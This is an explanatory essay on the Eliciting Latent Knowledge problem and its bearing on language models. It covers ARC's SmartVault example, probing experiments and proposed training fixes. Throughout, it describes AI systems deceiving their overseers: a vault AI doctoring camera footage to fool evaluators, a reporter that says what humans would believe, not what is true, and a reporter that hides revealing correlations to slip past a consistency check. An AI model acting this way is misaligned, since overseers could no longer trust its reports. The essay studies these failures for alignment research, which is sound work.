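# Eliciting Latent Knowledge and large language models: what the authors at the Alignment Research Center say

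## The vault example: a predictor, a reporter and two ways to answer

Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a machine learning model to report truthfully what it knows, even when humans cannot check the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report they published in December 2021 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC works on AI alignment, roughly the task of getting AI systems to do what people want. At the time, it was about a year old and consisted of Christiano and Xu, according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post on the prize contest that followed. Cotra worked at the funder Open Philanthropy.

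Latent knowledge is what a model has learned because it helps with the training task, although the model never outputs it. Christiano gives an example in the abstract of a talk, which Adrian Gerlach posted under the title *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model that predicts video may work out where objects are and how fast they are moving because that helps it predict the next frame, but it outputs only the frame.

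The 2021 report is mostly about a model that predicts camera footage, and it discusses language models only briefly. Whether its argument also applies to language models depends on what the camera example assumes.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by choosing a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad, and using gradient descent to change the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage. The network learns to predict a very large body of data, and a language model does this by predicting the next piece of text. Nobody has to label the data by hand because they already contain the right answers. The network learns other things at this stage because they lower the prediction loss.

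Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters, using a much smaller set of examples of a narrower task, such as answering questions. People often write or grade these examples. The loss then measures agreement with their judgments, so it cannot reward the truth where they are wrong or do not know. This causes most of the difficulty in ELK.

### How the vault works, and how it fails

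The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators (moving and switching parts that can stop a thief), too many for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans cannot follow most of the action sequences, but they can watch the predicted footage and judge whether things seem to have gone well. Another model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches through many possible action sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted footage this model scores highest.

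Nothing in this procedure checks the diamond itself. One sequence of actions might trap the robber, while another lets the robber leave with the diamond and feeds the camera a picture of it still on its pedestal. Both get the same score if the footage is the same, and the search picks the second if its footage looks slightly better. Christiano had told a similar story in an earlier post, *My research methodology*, and suggested how the trick might work. A system could set configuration files in a way that opens a security hole no human understands, then send an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He thought such a failure "pretty likely eventually", though far from certain and perhaps a long way off.

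Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras, perhaps watching one another, is sensible, but they do not want to rely on it. It may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they think people are in a dangerous position if they are adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Another option is to refuse to build systems that choose plans by their predicted results when people cannot understand the plans. The authors worry that if such systems turn out to be very effective, someone may deploy them anyway.

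### Adding a reporter

The authors' own proposal is to ask the predictor. It correctly predicted what the camera would show after the camera stopped showing the room, and they argue that it could not have done so without in some sense "knowing" about the tampering. This inference seems weaker than it first looks, because if the fake picture is exactly what an untouched camera would have shown, a predictor that knew nothing of the tampering would predict the same frames. The argument works only if the predictor expects the picture *because* of the tampering, as it does in the authors' test case, described below.

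Developers would fine-tune the network to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions in natural language. The reporter shares the part of the computation that works out what is going on. The first training strategy that the authors consider uses only questions that humans can answer very confidently. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and any tampering with the camera is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when a much stronger AI runs the vault and humans can no longer follow what is happening. The authors find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already built up an understanding of the scene and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

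### One robbery, two reporters

To see how the strategy could fail, one has to say something about how the predictor works inside. The authors suppose that it uses a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables, drawn as nodes, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the second depends on the first, and no arrows running in a circle. Each node has a set of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it (its parents). Multiplied together, these give the probability of any complete state of affairs:

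P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference in a Bayes net means fixing the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the possible values of the others. The predictor fixes two nodes, the first part of the video and the action sequence, then computes a joint distribution over everything else and reads off the second part of the video. The nodes in between represent everything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. The humans who label the training data have a different Bayes net. They also see the second part of the video, so they fix three nodes.

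A thief could walk out with the diamond while the camera continues to show it. At one point, the authors suppose that the predictor has a node for every position in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The human net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

The authors want the reporter to be a direct translator. It goes through the predictor's positions, finds the diamond, checks which of the human options covers those coordinates, and sets the human node to "inside a robber's pack". Then it answers from the human nodes as a human would, so when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, it answers no.

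The human simulator uses only the two parts of the video and the action sequence, not the predictor's positions, to work out what a human who saw them would believe. This can give a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human who has seen the first part of the video and the list of actions assigns a probability of 0.95 to the diamond being safe, 0.049 to a theft that the camera would show, and 0.001 to a theft hidden by a doctored picture. The second part of the video shows the diamond, which rules out the visible theft. That leaves 0.001 against 0.95, or about one chance in a thousand that the diamond is gone. The human simulator therefore answers that the diamond is safe, even if the predictor's own net puts it in the pack with near certainty.

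The two reporters give identical answers on the training data. In those examples the thief leaves in full view or the tampering is plain to see, so a person can infer the truth from the video, and translating the predictor's nodes gives the same answer. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, and the authors say it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a retelling for lay readers, likens the outcome to a coin flip. Human error would make matters worse, because the human simulator would reproduce even a single mistake in the labels and so get the lower loss. The authors mostly leave errors aside, partly because they see plausible ways to remove them from the training set and partly because the problem looks hard enough without them.

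The direct translator depends on functions that turn the predictor's nodes into human ones. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what these functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist". They answer that in cases like the stolen diamond anyone can see what the right translation would be, and a proposal that fails in such cases has failed whatever the general theory turns out to be. The vagueness would still matter a good deal for judging a successful proposal.

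### The builder and the breaker

The argument so far is one round of a game that the authors use as their research method. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a test case, here the two Bayes nets, and the builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in it. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder may object that the scenario is inconsistent, or ask for more detail to expose an inconsistency. If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. In later rounds, the builder tries richer training data and penalties meant to favour the direct translator. The authors hope to end with either a strategy that looks sound in theory and is ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy they can think of.

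The breaker does not have to show that a failure is likely. In the comments under *My research methodology*, the researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough for him to return to looking for algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as basically plausible until it is proven implausible. The authors do, however, set aside some reporters, such as one that answers correctly except when the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because ordinary methods for keeping networks simple would presumably prevent them.

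For a counterexample to count, the breaker must argue three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how humans would answer more or less any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is plainly wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case of robbery. Replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not.
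- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while it denies that the event took place.

The third condition has no formal definition. The authors offer informal signs, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and lowers the loss by doing so. They say that human judgment is the final arbiter until someone solves the problem. Relying on judgment is tolerable while every known proposal fails blatantly, but it would be less comfortable with a real network in which nobody can point to the node that represents the diamond.

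The second condition limits ELK to plain factual questions, which the authors call the narrow version of the problem. The question and answer must be plain, but the events behind them can be arbitrarily strange. In the discussion below the Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra explained that the case would still count if a robber used technology that no human could understand even with the AI's explanations, because a human can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room. The report illustrates the limit with an example in which tiny machines have entered a man's brain. When asked for a random number, he says seven. If the machines nudged him towards seven, the authors would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since humans have no better account of such choices. When asked for the capital of France, he says Paris. If a machine has replaced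 his memory and produces that word, it is clearly wrong to say that he answered Paris because he learned it in school, since people do have an account of how someone comes to know a capital, and that account is false here.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge also requires a solution to be competitive with the "unaligned benchmark", which is the same model trained without any attempt to make it honest. A model that can answer questions should need only a little more computation to train than the benchmark, run in similar time, and do about as well at the original task. Otherwise, people who can get the same performance for much less money may not pay for honesty. The requirement also rules out any scheme in which humans first learn everything the predictor knows, if that learning would take far more computation than training the predictor did.

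### Why the worst case

One clear counterexample is enough to rule out a strategy, even if the strategy might do well on the models that people actually train. The authors set this strict standard mainly because they fear a sudden breakdown. A method that works on systems of about human ability may depend on those systems being unable to outsmart people. It could fail soon after they can, with little warning and no time to find a replacement. Fast progress in AI would make this worse.

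They also think that the worst case may be easier to work on. A researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and can use toy cases, because a method that must always work must work in those too. In the report, Christiano puts the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at perhaps 50 per cent. In *My research methodology*, he gives about even odds that no big theoretical insights are coming and that experiments are all that matters, and he wants theoretical and experimental work to go on in parallel.

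The Bayes net is the easiest part of the example to object to, because no one expects a trained network to contain one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real model will reason messily, mixing simple heuristics, deduction and algorithms nobody has thought of. Their first reply is that a predictor that uses a Bayes net is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, so under the rules of the game a strategy has to work for it too. This answers the objection within the game, but it doesn't establish how often such a failure would happen.

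Their other replies are guesses about real networks. The authors expect a messy predictor to do something like Bayesian inference some of the time, along with many other things, and they would find it odd if a reporter that worked on messy predictors failed on a tidy one. They report that similar counterexamples apply to all the other simple test cases they tried. Christiano adds in the earlier post that he has seen no alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated. He argues that a bigger and messier model is more likely to have some part with a given desirable property, but less likely to have that property in every part. The authors do allow that messiness may change the model size at which a method fails. In what they call a caricature, a method that works until a pure Bayes net reaches a billion parameters might work until a realistic model reaches a trillion, because most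 of the realistic model's parameters would be doing something else.

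## What the 2021 report says about language models

Christiano and colleagues use language models to illustrate an ontology mismatch, in which the concepts a model uses to describe the world don't line up with the ones people use. A model might think in atoms where people think in solid objects. The authors find this a useful picture but don't think it very likely. A model might also use higher-level ideas that people lack, and predict events from principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which people would not even recognise the pieces of the model's picture as abstractions.

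*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives large language models as its example of the messy kind. According to the report, people can recognise some of the structures and computations inside such a model, but not many others. The models may think mostly in human concepts that researchers haven't found yet. They may also do some of their thinking in alien ways that have no short explanation, and they may become harder to understand as they reach and pass human ability. People could then still get predictions from them, but it would be "increasingly unclear" whether the models were using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

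The authors say only that each of these outcomes is possible, and they grant in a footnote that the optimistic stories, in which AI systems think in familiar terms, are plausible too. They also assume that a language model has beliefs distinct from its predictions about text. That distinction is much harder to draw for text than for the vault, where the beliefs are about a diamond and the predictions are about pixels.

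### A problem statement for any trained model

Eliciting Latent Knowledge uses video as its example, but the authors intended the problem to be more general. They explain in a footnote that they chose a model of observations because it is the cleanest and simplest case. They say the problem carries over "almost verbatim" to any other system trained by gradient descent that has acquired knowledge that helps it reach a low loss. A pretrained language model fits this description.

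The formal statement in their appendix is just as general. It starts with an architecture Mθ (a network whose parameters θ are not yet set), a loss ℒ(Mθ), and an optimisation algorithm that chooses parameters θ* to make the loss small. The loss might measure how well the model predicts real-world video or the labels people give to images. The trained model Mθ* is the unaligned benchmark.

A solution to ELK must supply a modified architecture Mθ⁺ and a procedure for training it. Mθ⁺ has the same inputs and outputs as the original, except that after producing its other outputs it can answer a question Q in natural language. Developers might minimise a modified loss ℒ⁺ from the start, or first find θ* and then fine-tune. To meet the requirement to be competitive, the trained model must run in about the same time as Mθ* and have about as low a loss ℒ when nobody asks it a question. When asked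 Q, it must also give an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than another answer A′.

For a language model, developers can check the first two conditions with timing measurements and tests on held-out text. The third depends on what it means to know something. Among the informal signs of knowledge that the authors list, two matter especially for text. One is that the fact is relevant to the loss, so the best outputs would have been different if the fact had been different. The other is that, on the particular input, the model achieves a lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would in a world where A was the better answer. The authors treat these as strong evidence when they occur together with the other signs, but not as necessary conditions.

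Language models seem to meet these criteria for some facts and not for others. When nearly everyone repeats a myth, people would write much the same text whether or not it was true. Learning the truth therefore does little to lower a model's loss, and a model that repeats the myth may not have learned anything more accurate. But to reliably predict the printed output of a computer program, a model has to track what the program does, whatever anyone believes about it.

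### The parts of the vault in a language model

The authors don't say which part of a language model corresponds to which part of the vault. One natural way to match them up is this:

| In the vault | In a pretrained language model |
|---|---|
| First part of the video | The text so far |
| Second part of the video | The text that comes next |
| Action sequence | No clear counterpart |
| Predictor | The pretrained network |
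| Nodes of the predictor's Bayes net | Activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to a prediction |
| Reporter | An added output, or the same network after fine-tuning on questions |
| Direct translator | Answers from what the activations represent about the situation behind the text |
| Human simulator | Answers with what a person who had read the same text would believe |

Suppose, as an invented example, that the text is a company's announcement that its new drug has passed a trial. The network was trained on many such announcements, and on the retractions that followed some of them. Something odd in the figures leads it to predict a retraction, which lowers its loss on later documents. If someone asks whether the trial was sound, the direct translator answers "probably not", while the human simulator answers "yes" because a careful reader of the announcement would see nothing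 wrong.

The comparison holds up to this point, but it fits the reporter less well. The vault's predictor produces only video, so it cannot answer a question until someone adds a reporter. A pretrained language model can already take a question and predict the words that follow. The model is not quite a human simulator in the report's sense, because it predicts what the writer of that particular text would say next. That writer may know more than the reader, be lying, or be a character in a novel. The model might continue the company's announcement with more good news, but describe the fraud if the text began with the heading of a regulator's report.

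The retelling in Astral Codex Ten omits this difference. Its language model works out what the questioner is most likely to believe, and when asked for a superintelligent insight, it replies that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems. This behavior is a better fit for a model that people have rewarded for convincing answers than for one trained only to predict text.

Language models also differ from the vault example in their training data. In the vault, human beliefs enter only through the labels used for fine-tuning. A language model's pretraining text consists largely of human statements, so the model is trained from the start to predict what people say. This probably makes the human simulator easy to learn, since the network already has a detailed model of what people believe. But the network has also had to connect words with the things they describe, so it may already have much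 of the mapping between words and things that a direct translator needs. A video predictor would have to learn all of that mapping from fine-tuning. The framing alone does not settle whether pretraining on text helps the human simulator or the direct translator more.

### When the predictor already models people

In the 2021 report's counterexamples, the human simulator contains its own description of how humans reason. In an appendix on weight-sharing (using the same parameters for two jobs), Christiano and colleagues concede that a realistic predictor would already need a good model of human behaviour. They think the reporter will almost inevitably reuse that model if developers train the predictor and reporter together. This would ordinarily be the case for a language model.

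Christiano had the same case in mind when he wrote about the problem earlier in 2021, and he gave some illustrative numbers. Suppose it takes N bits to specify the predictor's picture of the world, where N is a trillion. The direct translator needs another 10,000 bits for the rules that put this picture into words. The human simulator needs only another 1,000, because the picture already contains people and the simulator just has to point to where their answers come out. Training biased towards simple models will then favour the human simulator, at N + 1,000 bits, over the direct translator, at N + 10,000.

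His idea was to let the direct translator earn back its cost. Training would first specify both reporters and half of the world picture, leaving out how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits. It would then fill in the other half on the condition that the two reporters agree on a set of questions with reliable answers. Very few of the possible ways for people to use words satisfy that condition. If only one in 2^10,000 does, the condition itself supplies 10,000 bits of the specification, and the total is

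(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

At best this removes the human simulator's advantage. To favour the direct translator, Christiano wanted to add examples in which a more careful labelling process catches mistakes that ordinary labellers make. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, based on joint work with him, describes numerous problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

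By December the authors had set weight-sharing aside. Even if a training method prevents the reporter from using the predictor's model of humans, the reporter can still build its own, which may be simpler than translating from a very complicated predictor. To prevent that as well, a method has to rely on something other than simplicity, and then it matters little where the model of humans came from. The authors therefore think a reporter with its own model of humans is the harder problem. It is also a more general counterexample, because it applies even if the predictor knows nothing about people.

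They also doubt that the presence of humans in the predictor could make ELK easier. Both reporters describe how humans answer questions, so both help equally to specify the part of the predictor that represents humans. Any advantage for the direct translator would have to come from the rest of the predictor, which is the same as the original problem.

This is a reasonable choice for people who want a method that works in the worst case. As a result, though, the report contains little analysis of the situation that seems most likely in a language model, where a very good model of what people say already exists and drives the output.

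### An experiment with French

In the 2021 post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposes a way to study the question in language models. He considers a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The model has learned to predict both English and French text, but without a large set of translations. Developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences.

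Suppose they can check answers about grammar in a textbook and word meanings in a dictionary, but cannot judge tone. They fine-tune the model on grammar and meanings, then ask it whether the writer of a sentence seems angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone because it uses tone to predict the next words. The experiment tests whether its answers will reflect what it has learned. Bilingual speakers can grade the answers about tone here, though nobody could in the situation that ELK is about. Since some subjects are harder than others, Christiano suggests picking one, such as grammar, and comparing models fine-tuned on it with models that were not.

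Developers could also divide the material by difficulty, for example by training on sentences at school reading levels and testing on college-level ones. Christiano wanted only three to five categories, although machine learning usually generalises better from a thousand. He thought the real problem would involve a few large jumps, from questions people can answer quickly to those that take careful thought, then to questions where only a very thorough analysis catches the mistakes, and then to those people never get right.

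He guessed that the simplest version would fail and that it would help to train the model to give plausible answers in the unchecked category. For example, someone who knows no French can still see that "en colère means 'angry'" does not answer a question about the tone of a sentence. A model trained not to give such replies would either tell the truth or bluff convincingly. Because it has to tell the truth in the other categories, telling the truth everywhere might be easiest to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 per cent.

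A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* was more pessimistic and put the chance of a negative result above 80 per cent. The commenter argued that the training is consistent with complete honesty, with answers that are coherent but often wrong, and with everything in between. Christiano replied that staying coherent takes a lot of work, and that a model can hardly do it without understanding what the terms mean to humans. He added that enough checks would leave few ways of answering, and that honesty might be the easiest of them to learn. They disagree about how far the checks would rule out answers that are coherent but wrong, which the experiment could help to measure.

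Christiano did not expect the human simulator to appear in systems like GPT-3, although he believed that it would eventually be a severe problem. His biggest concern about the experiment was that pretraining may push the model towards honesty, because honest answers about French sentences are much closer to what people have written than convincing nonsense is. This help would disappear on tasks that no human understands, since the training text contains nothing about them. In the comments he called the pretraining bias "fairly likely to be adequate" for GPT-3 and was more doubtful about other domains. He suggested using a system that plays Go or StarCraft and training it to explain the game. Success with a language model would be weaker evidence, because pretraining on human text may have contributed to it.

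### Looking for truth in the activations

The best-known early test took a different approach. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for something in a model's activations that behaves like truth, without using any human labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They ran the language model on both and recorded the activations. Then they trained a small classifier to turn the activations for each statement into a probability p that it is true, using the loss

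[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises a classifier that stays undecided. If it gives 0.5 to both statements, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A classifier that swaps true and false gets the same loss, so the researchers have to work out afterwards which is which.

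Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the method was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the models' own answers after correcting for any bias towards "yes" or "no". It also did well in some cases where a prompt had led the model to give false answers. Burns did not take this to show that the method could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say. He guessed that the models of the time might represent only what a human would say.

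Burns was more hopeful about later models. He gave the example of a language model that has learned to predict future news very well from dated news articles, and so has learned things its human readers don't know. If such a model is given a list of very hard questions with correct answers, it should predict that the next answer will be correct too, and it can predict that answer better if it represents what is true. Burns put the chance that future models would represent truth in a similarly simple way at 75 to 80 per cent, though mostly because he counted cases in which researchers could easily modify a model to do so.

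Christiano agreed, in a comment, that this was more likely than not, at least for some time past human level. He thought the main question was how simply a network represents truth. If a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read off whether a claim is true, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the 2021 report, and training should find it fairly easily, with or without labels. He was much less sure why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims about them so simply, and the results did not settle this. He was not surprised that a network contains features close to what it is about to output, so he wanted to see larger gains over the model's own answers. He estimated that the method improved on those answers about half as much as a classifier trained with labels did.

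Christiano and colleagues had made a related point in their appendix on interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. If a single neuron shows whether the diamond is in the room, researchers can find it by hand or by fine-tuning. In the hard cases, a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, and a reporter can easily make up the structure that researchers are looking for. The success of a simple classifier on today's models is therefore little evidence that it would work in those cases. An alignment researcher who examined the paper by Burns and colleagues also later judged its results somewhat overstated and its basic method not particularly promising.

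When a model's output matches its knowledge, a classifier that seems to detect that knowledge may only be predicting the output. In 2023 another group of researchers built "quirky" language models to distinguish these cases. Using 12 datasets, they fine-tuned the models to make systematic errors when, and only when, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, could usually still identify the right answer when the model gave the wrong one, especially in the middle layers.

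The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AUROC is 0.95 without Bob and 0.35 with Bob. Recovering 89 per cent of the gap would raise the AUROC with Bob to about 0.88. The 89 per cent is not the share of questions that the probe got right.

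The probe recovered 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train it. These harder questions are closer to the cases that matter for ELK. The results are good evidence that a language model can keep the right answer in a readable form while outputting a wrong one. But the researchers also knew the answers to the hard questions, and they chose the rule that the models' errors followed, whereas a human simulator's errors would follow from what people believe.

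More recent work returns to training the model itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a 2025 study by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, describes an algorithm that draws skills out of pretrained language models without human labels. It did about as well as training on human labels at recognising common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems and judging how helpful a reply is. The researchers also used it to train a chat assistant from the base version of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5, and this assistant did better than a similar one trained with human supervision. The misconceptions task is the closest to ELK because it covers questions where popular belief differs from the truth. But people know the right answers and have written many of them down, so Christiano's concern about his French experiment applies to this result too.

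## Proposed fixes, the 2022 prize and how far the counterexamples reach

The experiments with language models use questions whose answers people already know. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would also work when nobody knows the answer, and much of their 2021 report consists of proposed fixes, each with a counterexample. Some fixes give the reporter better training data. Others add a penalty to the loss based on how the reporter works out its answers. Each counterexample depends on assumptions about the predictor, and a language model may not satisfy all of them.

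### Better training data

In the original strategy, the labels come from someone who watches the video. The first fix is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer now gets a higher loss than the direct translator.

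The counterexample is a reporter that still reasons with human concepts, but more thoroughly than any observer. It checks for all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9, so its answers match the operator's labels. It fails only later, when a stronger AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The next fix is to have AI assistants extend what humans know by helping them do science, using methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. The authors assume that the assistants are honest and work well. They object that gradient descent may learn things about the world with far fewer resources than any process that people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train,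 and a solution to ELK is allowed to add only a little to what the original model needs.

Imitative generalization tries to avoid this drawback. It searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best, and people then use the new picture to label the videos. But the picture that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to diamonds or robbers. The authors still see some hope. If aliens gave us the code of a simulation we were living in, we might match its parts to familiar objects far faster than we could have discovered the code, because the right match might be obvious once we saw it. The authors cannot yet say how people would recognise the right match.

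The objections to AI assistance and imitative generalization depend on the assumption that gradient descent finds knowledge that people could not reach with the same resources. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this assumption plausible but allows that someone might show it is false. Language models learn largely from human writing, so for them the assumption seems most reasonable for patterns in text that nobody has described.

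A recent theorem supports the authors' doubts about relying on data. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe training with causal influence diagrams, which resemble Bayes nets but have extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect without making a mistake. A model that judges the code and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict both do perfectly in training, but they give different answers about code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. According to the theorem, a training strategy that doesn't favor any one of the agents that do equally well in training may produce the agent that imitates the evaluator, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the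 agent can learn, every fully capable agent is an imitator.

This confirms that good labels alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the ontology mismatch behind ARC's counterexamples. The theorem doesn't rule out penalties on a model's internal workings, because these can make training favour one agent over another. Pretraining might do the same for a language model if it pushes the model towards honesty, as Christiano suspected in his French experiment.

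### Penalties on the reporter

The simplest penalty is on complexity. It could favor the direct translator, which only needs rules for finding each human concept in the predictor, while the human simulator has to contain a whole human picture of the world. But the human simulator stays the same size as the predictor grows, and translation may become more complicated without any obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that represents the world as physical fields and a question about how many people are in a room. They admit this example is not particularly realistic, but say it is "already plausible" that translation is quite complex for existing deep learning models.

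The counterexample also requires translation to be more complex than simulating human reasoning. But the classifiers that use a weighted sum of a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true suggest that translation is fairly simple for at least some familiar questions.

Developers could also penalise computation time. The human simulator has to reason through its whole picture of the world to answer a question, whereas the direct translator might just look up the answer. If the predictor has, say, 10¹³ nodes, even a lookup could take a long time. But the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow as the predictor gets larger. The counterexample therefore assumes that the training questions never force the human simulator to do very hard reasoning. The authors cannot rule out that a clever set of questions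 would do so, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

Another penalty relies on the order of the predictor's computations. It grows with all the computation behind the activations the reporter reads, so it is smaller for earlier activations. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, but the human simulator has to wait for the predicted video. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and who will steal it only if nobody can notice. The predictor can compute that a human will believe the diamond is safe before it can compute whether the theft happens. A reporter can therefore be faster than the direct translator by answering "safe" as soon as the activations show either that the diamond will be safe or that a human will think so.

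This penalty seems even weaker for a language model. If the human simulator answers like someone who has read the text so far, it needs only the model's input, which is available before the model computes anything. Penalising late activations would then not discourage it.

The authors also consider penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. The human simulator uses only the videos and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represents those the same way, while the direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. A bad reporter can get around the penalty by memorising what its predictor should look like, making spot checks, and giving nonsense answers if a check fails. This is easy only if the predictor has a short description, as when a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms. The authors say that the reporter is apparently much simpler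 than the predictor in the typical case, where they think the penalty has significant promise. A language model with billions of separately learned parameters has no obvious short description, so the counterexample seems to fit it poorly.

### Strange correlations

The last penalty in the main text is for answers that look reasonable individually but make little sense together. In the report's example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over a certain set of inputs, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened.

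Some action sequences have an innocuous-looking property, X. For instance, they might repeatedly access one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and help to disable the camera. The predictor accounts for this effect and puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent given X. A human can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, and still puts the chance at 1 per cent. Both put the chance that the vault stops the robber at 1 per cent. Given X, the chance that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50 per cent by the predictor's estimate and about 2 per cent by the human's.

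The direct translator reports the predictor's own estimate. If tampering and a successful defence are independent, the chance of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5 per cent.

The human simulator takes only the predicted video from the predictor, and the diamond looks safe in half of the predictions. A human who sees the diamond thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, so the simulator gives each about 25 per cent. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. To the human, both together have a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, out of the 0.02 in which the diamond looks safe. That is 0.5 per cent of the cases in which it looks safe, or 0.25 per cent of all cases with X. (The authors print 0.5 per cent for the human simulator too, apparently without the final halving.)

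| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

The human simulator's answers imply that tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together, a much stronger negative correlation than anything in the predictor's model would explain. A penalty on such correlations would favour the direct translator. Some of the correlation could be real, because the vault might have the resources to do only one of the two things, but the human simulator would still report a stronger negative correlation than the direct translator.

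A bad reporter could start from the human simulator's answers, look for correlations that would give it away, and adjust its answers to hide them. To do this, it has to know where humans misjudge what the camera will show. Finding these errors by running a huge predictor many times would be slow, so the counterexample assumes that a smaller model can reveal them. If the human's net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might be enough. The authors call their general argument that cheating is possible and takes little computation "very far from watertight".

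Consistency checks are easy to apply to a language model, since people can ask it many related questions and compare the answers. Burns and colleagues used a simple example, a loss that compares a statement with its negation. But a human simulator would pass this check, because people know that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

### The prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose fixes. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for submissions received before 15 February. A winning proposal had to survive every counterexample described so far, but it didn't have to solve ELK. ARC reserved the top amount for ideas it had not considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

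*ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers submissions made before 14 January. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

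The 2022 prize results group the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them, and illustrate some of these counterexamples with the diamond and the camera. They do not mention language models.

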